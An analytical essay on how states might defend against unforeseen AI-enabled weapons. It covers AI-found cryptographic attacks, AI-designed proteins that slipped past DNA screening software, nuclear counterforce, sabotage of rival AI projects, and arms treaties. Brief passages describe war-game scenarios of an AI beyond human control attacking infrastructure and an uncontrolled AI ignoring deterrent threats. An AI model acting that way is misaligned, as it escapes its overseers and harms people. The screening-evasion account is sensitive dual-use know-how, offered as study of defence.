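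HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To forge signatures, an attacker has to recover a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of symmetry would make this much easier, but nobody had found one that an attacker could use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, found one. One agent considered the crucial idea and rejected it, and a second worked out how to exploit it. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mainly gave advice on managing the project.

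The attack reduced the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK, which serves only as a target for codebreakers, from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic's program would need less than four hours on one large server to do this. The attack remains impractical against the two versions intended for real use, at 2<sup>108</sup> and 2<sup>182</sup> operations, but restoring their original level of security would require doubling the key size. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers withdrew HAWK the next day because the obvious repairs would have made it uncompetitive. No product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

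The cost was about a tenth of what Generous and colleagues had allowed for one promising idea from a human team. But their argument depends on results being easy to check, and not all of them were. The same model also found a way to make the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. It took about a week to find the method, and two researchers then spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that it was correct. They could check the HAWK attack by running it, but the AES attack would need about 2<sup>105</sup> encrypted messages, far more than anyone could collect, so they had to follow the reasoning instead. A factory that produced thousands of such results each week would quickly run out of people to check them.

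### Lattice cryptography

Anthropic's next discovery concerned standards already in use. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. Three support the security of lattice cryptography. The fourth gives a new way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, the basis of NIST's standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM already protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the web, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

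The attack means that enlarging the building blocks of a structured lattice adds much less security than designers had thought. Cryptographers had expected the number of steps needed to break the lattice to grow roughly exponentially with *n*, the size of each block, so that doubling *n* would double the number of digits in the step count. With a fixed number of blocks, the new attack takes about *n*<sup>log *n*</sup> steps, so the number of digits grows only with the square of log *n*. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises log *n* from 8 to 9, which increases the number of digits by just over a quarter (81/64).

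The attack is still hopeless at the sizes now in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. The assessment comes from a panel of cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks before publication. The panel expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether any improvement would threaten the standards. On 3 December NIST said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

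The panel advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards and to build systems in which operators can quickly replace one method with another. It also recommended combining methods that rest on different mathematics. Most browser traffic already pairs ML-KEM with an older algorithm, but the older algorithm protects only against ordinary computers, and the new attack needs a quantum computer. The panel also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. These records would show how hard the companies had searched when they found no attack.

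### DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In October 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that the software often failed to recognise. Working only on computers, the team generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins and tested them on four screening programs, one of which missed more than three quarters of the variants.

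The researchers worked privately with the software's suppliers for months before they published. After the repairs, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to still work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so it could not say how many would have been dangerous.

Screening software checks against a list of named dangers. After the changes made in the study, it also recognises things that resemble the entries, but a protein unlike anything on the list would probably still pass.

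### Repairing systems already in use

In all three cases, the finder wanted to help and told the people who could act. The repairs were also easy by military standards. HAWK had no users, the screening companies only had to update their software, and ML-KEM needed no urgent repair.

A harder case appeared on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the next day the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber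 Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a new and valid discovery, said his agency had learned of it through classified channels, and declined to name the algorithms.

The finders have again cooperated, but the remedy is much slower. British guidance from 2025 gave organisations until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), published on the day of the confirmation, warns that cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to and that organisations have to keep pace. Even an immediate switch could not protect messages a rival has already recorded and might decrypt later.

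Hardware can take much longer to fix. In the late 1960s John Walker, who worked in US Navy communications, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union. The secrets are generally thought to have revealed how well the Americans could track Soviet submarines. Even knowing this, the Soviet navy could replace its fleet only as fast as it could build new boats. It introduced quieter ones from the late 1970s, but its first attack submarines to come close to American standards, the Akula class, entered service only in the mid-1980s.

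A navy that found such a flaw in its own submarines would also have to keep it secret until the repair was finished. The rate at which outsiders rediscover secret software flaws gives a rough idea of the risk. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in one private collection in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of several widely used programs and put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 per cent. HAWK's designers had at most two months' notice of their flaw. At 20 per cent a year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within two months is about 4 per cent. Over ten years it is 89 per cent, and even at RAND's lower rate it is 44 per cent.

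A flaw in a submarine may be harder to rediscover than one in a web browser, because few people can experiment on a submarine. But both studies predate AI that can search for flaws, and a rival that makes ten times as many attempts should find more flaws. A defender that discovers a weakness in fielded hardware would be unwise to count on ten years to fix it.

### Searching from behind

Anthropic found these weaknesses with some of the most capable existing models. It says that a year earlier, language models could not analyse even the most basic ciphers. A defender whose models were only a year behind would therefore probably have found no weaknesses in HAWK and concluded that it was sound.

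Extra computing power makes up for some of a weaker model's disadvantage, but only where that model has some chance of success. A physicist in 1900 could have made a million guesses about what destroyed Hiroshima without thinking of the neutron. Generous and colleagues accept that the United States would need a capability comparable to its adversary's, so their proposal suits a country that is level or slightly behind. A country decades behind could still use it to find its rival's more obvious options, which is worthwhile because the rival might use those first.

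The search is also less effective when it requires building something. If the rival has better laboratories as well as better models, the defender may have the right material for a magnetic sensor on its list of candidates for years without knowing it is the right one.

### Dangerous knowledge

A defender that discovers a weapon can lose control of it. The NSA discovered the Windows flaw that made the WannaCry attack possible and, according to the *Washington Post*, used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. The agency warned the company only after losing control of its tool for exploiting the flaw, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017, a month before WannaCry. Unlike Anthropic with HAWK, the NSA had a use for the flaw, which it would have lost on every computer that was repaired. A laboratory that searches for weapons on behalf of a defence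 ministry will often be tempted to keep its discoveries secret for the same reason.

Defensive research can also look like preparation for an attack. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, and another American agency built a small plant in Nevada to see whether terrorists could make biological weapons with commercial equipment. Both projects used harmless substitutes. When the *New York Times* revealed them in September 2001, some arms control experts said the projects came close to breaching the treaty banning biological weapons, which allows defensive research. A rival that learned of such a project might well expand its own programme in response. Generous and colleagues recognise the danger of an arms race, but they raise it about building new means of retaliation, not about the search for new weapons.

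Some of this risk is avoidable. Wittmann's team gave its most sensitive data and methods to an independent biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see them, and *Science* agreed to publish on those terms. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria reached their conclusion without making any. But a government cannot always determine by reasoning alone whether a weapon would work, and a more convincing test brings it closer to having the weapon.

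### Whether anyone acts on the warning

The United States had ample warning of Sputnik's effect. In 1946 engineers at Project RAND, the forerunner of the RAND Corporation, wrote that a satellite would have repercussions "comparable to the explosion of the atomic bomb". A 1955 government policy paper predicted that the first country to launch one would gain considerable prestige. Even after the Soviet Union announced that it intended to launch one, the United States did not treat its own satellite as urgent.

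According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, leaders may ignore such a warning because it comes too early, concerns something that seems improbable, competes with an immediate crisis or doesn't suit their agenda. Reviews after a disaster then tend to focus on why intelligence agencies failed to warn, which lets the politicians who ignored the warning escape blame. Langan Riekhof and Lin want such reviews to examine why nobody had prepared and what the consequences were. They also want leaders to have an official contrarian who argues for taking improbable dangers seriously.

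An AI factory could produce so many warnings that they become easier to ignore. Suppose, using invented figures, that it proposes 10,000 weapons a week, of which ten would work, and that a first check is right 99 per cent of the time. The check will pass nearly all of the ten, along with about 100 that would not work, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real. After many false alarms, officials may not read the real ones carefully.

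RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give some evidence of how officials might respond. In each, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario, run six times, that resembles a warning from a laboratory. Intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, and an American company then says it has already done so and asks for government support.

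The participants struggled to judge whether the technical claims were true, whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, and how much time they had. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. An AI factory could help judge the technical claims, but the participants also disagreed about which danger mattered more.

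In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, participants most wanted to know who was responsible for an attack, which a search for weapons cannot reveal. Smith and colleagues describe four runs of the scenario, which begins after a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China had launched the attack, participants wanted to deter further Chinese action around Taiwan. If an AI beyond anyone's control had launched it, they wanted China's help to stop the AI spreading. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They did not know which machines the government could shut down.

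Participants in the exercises with a biological scenario also wanted better information. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 people faced a simulated pandemic, caused by an AI-generated virus that had escaped by accident. They gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

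These exercises are limited evidence about officials. Only 17 of the 50 places in the Robot Insurgency runs went to current or former members of the government, and analysts filled the rest. People in an imaginary crisis also have good reason to want better warning, but it is much less clear that they would fund a countermeasure years ahead, when the only sign of danger was a result from their own laboratory.

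Deciding in advance how to respond to a finding might make action more likely. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest writing and rehearsing response plans for particular surprises, such as a quantum computer that can break current encryption. A navy could do the same for its submarines. For example, it might plan to change patrol routes at once and release money for a countermeasure if its own researchers detected one from beyond a certain distance.

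## Retaliation and prevention when defence fails

A defender that has neither found nor blocked a rival's new weapon can still threaten to strike back. Deterrence by punishment looks well suited to unforeseen weapons because the threat is the same whatever the rival invents. To carry it out, the defender must know whom to punish, and enough of its forces must survive, along with someone who can order them to act.

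Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think this greatly limits what a lead in AI can achieve. They told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that rivals of a state with a secure second strike must be careful about threatening anything it values highly, such as its territory or the survival of its government. In a dispute between two such states, the one willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war tends to prevail, even if it is much weaker. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, but have had little success coercing it.

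A rival could prevent a second strike by destroying the whole arsenal at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles that survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could help with all three, but that the victim has cheap ways to respond. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An army can hang netting over roads, build dummy missile launchers and drive the real ones faster. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Even an attack that kills a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

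These measures work against sensors that the defender understands. A recording would not fool a sensor that detects something other than sound. A defender that relies on the threat of retaliation therefore still has to predict what might find its submarines, even though it does not have to predict which weapon might hit its cities.

Academics and American governments have also long disagreed about how much of an arsenal must survive to deter an attack. China has about 600 nuclear warheads, so a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of them would leave 60. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think the remaining warheads would do so much damage that the attacker's success would be meaningless. American governments have held that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A rival that reasons this way might attack even if it expected some warheads to survive.

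Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about very fast AI progress. If AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, their forces will be vulnerable for periods of time. These states might not know they are vulnerable. They could see a rival covering the ocean with sensors, but a rival's better analysis of data it already collects might leave no outward sign. The pace of AI progress since March makes this exception more important.

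### Six requirements for a disarming strike

Govind Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more worried. Writing in AI Frontiers in June 2026, he listed six things that an attacker would have to do to disarm a nuclear state:

- stop the victim from launching its missiles on warning, before the attack arrives;
- find and destroy its submarines;
- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
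- destroy its missile silos;
- shoot down the missiles that survive;
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks cost, more than physics, has kept these out of reach. If AI does most of the engineering, an attacker could afford many radar satellites to look for the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface, and underwater drones to follow the submarines. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He thinks this could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make an attack easier for leaders to consider.

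In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale considers a sudden attack in peacetime the most feasible. Most mobile launchers would then be in their garages, and only a few submarines would be at sea. Missiles fired from near the victim's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while its leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the warning and order a reply. He estimates that a state could be ready to attack two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

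The plan works best as a surprise, but it relies on missile defences that would be very hard to hide. Pimpale expects these to take three to five years to build, and shortages of factories or parts could delay them further. A state that saw a rival building them would probably send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers well before the defences were ready. Pimpale accepts that missile defence fits an open build-up better than a secret one.

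### Missiles against interceptors

The attacker needs missile defences because the rest of its strike will almost certainly miss something. Whether it can afford them depends on the cost-exchange ratio. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The attacker must then spend ten dollars on interceptors for every dollar spent on missiles, so a state that relies on retaliation can easily stay ahead. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the attacker needs to spend only ten cents for every dollar spent on missiles.

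That assumes interceptors become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts only that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The interceptor would then still cost as much as the missile.

The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough for one missile. Pimpale puts the success rate of America's present long-range interceptors at 55 per cent. If their failures are independent, it takes four to stop one warhead with 96 per cent confidence. Most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the same question, says the United States would need more than 1,600 in orbit to be sure of destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile.

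| Price of an interceptor | Interceptors needed per missile | Cost of stopping a $1 million missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | $10 million |
| $1 million | 1 | $1 million |
| $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | 4 | $400,000 |
| $100,000 | 1,600, in orbit | $160 million |

The last row applies when many missiles launch from one place at the same time, so that each needs its own 1,600 interceptors. If they launch from places far apart, different parts of the same network can intercept them. A state that wants to get past the shield would therefore fire a large salvo from a few locations.

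Pimpale could reply that the attacker only has to stop the missiles its first strike missed. He suggests putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At $100,000 each, they would cost $10 billion, not counting launches, and could stop about 62 missiles like the Hwasong-18 launched together. But the essay says that modern missiles, which climb faster, would require many times more interceptors. If they required five times as many, the network could stop about twelve. One Russian Borei-class submarine carries sixteen, so on these figures even very cheap interceptors would not make up for missing a single submarine.

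### Using the time that deterrence buys

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises two more difficulties for an attacker. The first is that a missile shield takes years to build, which would give a rival time to build more warheads or sabotage the work. Even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for its planned shield, Golden Dome, was three years. The second is that a state can deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile, for example by firing a torpedo at a coastal city or smuggling a bomb into the country beforehand. Pimpale thinks sonar and ordinary torpedoes could stop Poseidon, Russia's long-range nuclear torpedo, but these defences would not stop a bomb that was already in the country.

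A desperate state could also build bombs designed to produce as much fallout as possible and threaten to set them off on its own territory. No missile defence could stop these bombs, but they would kill far more of the state's own people than of the enemy's. Pimpale estimates that they might kill tens of thousands to millions of people in a distant country, depending on the number of bombs and how well people protected themselves. He regards such weapons as a last resort, partly because every other country would object to them.

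Despite these difficulties, the essay does not conclude that nuclear weapons would protect a lagging state for good. They would give it time to develop new means of retaliation, but it could use that time well only if it had its own AI. China probably could, but Russia has almost no AI industry, and the essay predicts that its position will decay until the country is vulnerable to political collapse. The smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome. In this view, the ability to launch a second strike gives a country time, as territory to fall back on did for Finkel's successful armies, which still had to come up with a response.

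The leading state might never need to attack. It could build up its economic and conventional military strength and then demand one concession at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. This would be risky, because nobody can be sure which demand would lead a frightened government to use its nuclear weapons. But it shows why a nuclear threat suited to protecting national survival is of little use against many smaller losses, and even less against a rival that secretly breaks a cipher.

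### Knowing whom to strike

An aggressor has little reason to fear retaliation if nobody can identify it. This has rarely been a worry with nuclear missiles, because satellites detect the launch and debris from the explosion can help identify where the bomb came from. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could lead to weapons that are much harder to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or germs that cause no illness for a long time. An attacker could also use AI to spread false evidence about who was responsible.

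Tracing even a crude biological attack can take years. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect, Bruce Ivins, who worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

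Uncertainty about attribution doesn't remove the threat of retaliation. A government that sees a one in ten chance of being identified may still be deterred if the punishment is the loss of its cities. But the victim must be willing to act on poor evidence, and few governments would destroy a country because it was probably guilty. A third country might also frame one of two rivals, hoping they would fight. Generous and colleagues add that an AI beyond human control might not respond to threats at all.

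If the attacker is known, the defender still has to keep some means of striking back. Generous and colleagues think preparing many different means is safer than trying to fix every weakness in the present ones. The United States has developed a range of weapons it chose not to deploy, and a method that defeats its existing forces would not defeat all of them. The researchers expect AI to suggest more options.

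Having several different means of retaliation makes it harder for a rival to disable them all, but a shared weakness limits the benefit. Suppose a rival has a 20 per cent chance of disabling any one of them. If the defender has three that share no weakness, the rival's chance of disabling all three is 0.8 per cent. If all three receive their orders through one network, which the rival has a 5 per cent chance of disabling, its overall chance rises to nearly 6 per cent. Adding a fourth means of retaliation on the same network would only reduce that to about 5 per cent.

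Generous and colleagues fear an arms race, which could follow because a new weapon that can be reliably used to retaliate can usually also be used to attack first, and a rival has no good way of telling which its owner intends. Keeping the weapons secret would avoid alarming the rival but would also fail to deter it. The defender has to reveal that it has several means of striking back without revealing enough for the rival to disable them.

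### Sabotaging a rival's AI

Another option is to stop the rival before it has the weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers will do this to any country that seems close to dominating the others through superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks). The expectation that rivals will disable such a project should deter every government from attempting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

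Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly serious measures a state could take against a rival's AI project. It would begin by spying on the project, then secretly sabotage the training of its models. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and eventually with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as on the surface, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

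Sabotage appeals to a defender worried about unlisted weapons because the defender doesn't have to guess what the rival's AI will invent. If the sabotage comes in time, nothing has to survive a first attack either. The defender does have to know which project is dangerous and roughly when it will become so. Pimpale points out that destroying data centres mostly prevents the training of new models. Existing models need little computing power to run, so sabotage is of little use once the rival has a model good enough to design the weapons, and of no use once the rival has built them.

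#### Whether anyone could see the moment coming

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold questions whether states could judge the timing. He points out that intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but a better training method might matter just as much and leave no such trace. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials partly for this reason. A breakthrough could also come too fast for anyone to respond, or in one of many scattered laboratories. The spying needed to keep watch could itself cause a crisis, especially as it would look much like an attempt to steal the technology.

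Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. A country that stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service might be attacked, while one with a new kind of model might go unnoticed until it was too late to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposals. They want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and to allow inspections, so that states have less to guess about. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. They say that, according to most forecasts, this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also note that sabotage, unlike retaliation, does not depend on anyone knowing who did it, since a project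 can be worth abandoning simply because somebody is likely to wreck it.

Every approach suffers from poor information, but sabotage suffers more than most. A country can build up reserves for years without knowing exactly how far its rival has got, but it has to decide at a particular time whether to attack a data centre, and fear can lead it to act on very little evidence. Suppose a government thinks that being dominated would be ten times as bad as the conflict that sabotage would start, and that the sabotage would work. By that reasoning, it should attack as soon as it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the project will succeed. At that threshold, about nine attacks in ten would be against projects that would not have succeeded.

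The proposed line is also hard to locate, because AI has taken over AI research gradually. Even METR, which had staff inside Anthropic and the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. A foreign intelligence service would normally have much less access.

The threat of sabotage may not deter a determined rival. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project, and that guarding against it would leave less money for research.

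Past sabotage and bombing have had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in a 1981 air strike, but Iraq then pursued a secret uranium enrichment programme. Inspectors discovered its scale only after the 1991 war. An AI programme might become easier to hide as the technology improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to make any deterrence based on such attacks temporary. They also worry that somebody will fail to understand the threat, as could happen with nuclear weapons.

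The strategy also conflicts with plans for resilience. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, because deterrence depends on leaving them vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would instead make data centres harder to disrupt. A country that protected its data centres to survive a surprise could look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance.

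### Treaties

Most arms treaties limit weapons that negotiators can name and count, but a few are broader. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins of any origin in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so it covers agents nobody had thought of when diplomats wrote it. But it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme after signing.

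In the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit missile defences, with an attached statement that they would discuss limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles". In 1985, the Reagan administration was interested in lasers that could shoot down missiles, and it argued that the treaty allowed it to develop and test them. Many of the treaty's negotiators disagreed. A clause about unknown weapons can commit governments to talks, but they may interpret it to suit themselves once they want such a weapon.

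Negotiators could instead limit what the inventions depend on, above all the computing power used for AI. Pimpale thinks computing power would be much easier to check than a trained model's abilities, although the abilities matter more for weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep an unverifiable promise to halt AI development, because their armed forces want the same abilities that make AI dangerous.

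#### What the leader would gain

A harder problem is that the leading country has little reason to sign an arms treaty. Pimpale argues that past treaties worked when both sides faced similar burdens. A country whose AI lead is growing will bargain based on the strength it expects to have later, so the other side will see its terms as unfair.

Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100. The leader could get 55 of it today but expects 80 in five years, and each side will lose 15 by competing until then. The leader will therefore refuse any treaty that gives it less than 65. The follower can expect only 5 from competing, so even a very bad treaty is better for it than none. But it has 45 today, and its government would have to explain to the public why it was giving up at least 10. Pimpale suggests that the concessions might include minerals, access to markets and claims in space.

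The follower can get better terms by increasing the leader's losses from competing. If sabotage raises those losses from 15 to 30, the leader should accept as little as 50. This is why Pimpale thinks a treaty limiting AI would become more likely once the two sides were sabotaging each other.

The leader's promise also has to remain believable after the leader has become stronger. Pimpale compares giving security for this promise to a stranded traveller leaving his driving licence with a taxi driver until he pays the fare. The leader could place missile designs or AI models in trust, to be released to the follower if the leader broke the treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* considers guarantees that a state's AI development will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, even if the balance of power changes. Any such arrangement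 can survive a surprise only if inspectors keep up with a leader that is getting better at hiding things. Pimpale suggests using AI inspectors whose memories the host can erase after each visit, so that they can examine secret work without revealing it.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a promise that the leading country could make without a treaty not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They see two main obstacles. The gains from breaking the promise could become so large that no ordinary penalty would matter, and the people in charge could be replaced or be changed by having so much power. They think it would be very hard to reassure rivals who were certain that the United States was about to gain complete dominance. But rivals may doubt that such dominance is possible or expect it to be temporary, and then a promise that made them only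 somewhat less afraid might be enough to prevent a war.

Patell and Guest argue that offering such a promise is in the leader's own interest, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging to the leader even if it won. This is true only while its rivals can still do it serious harm. A follower that waits to negotiate until it has lost both its second-strike capability and its ability to sabotage the leader's AI will have much less to bargain with.
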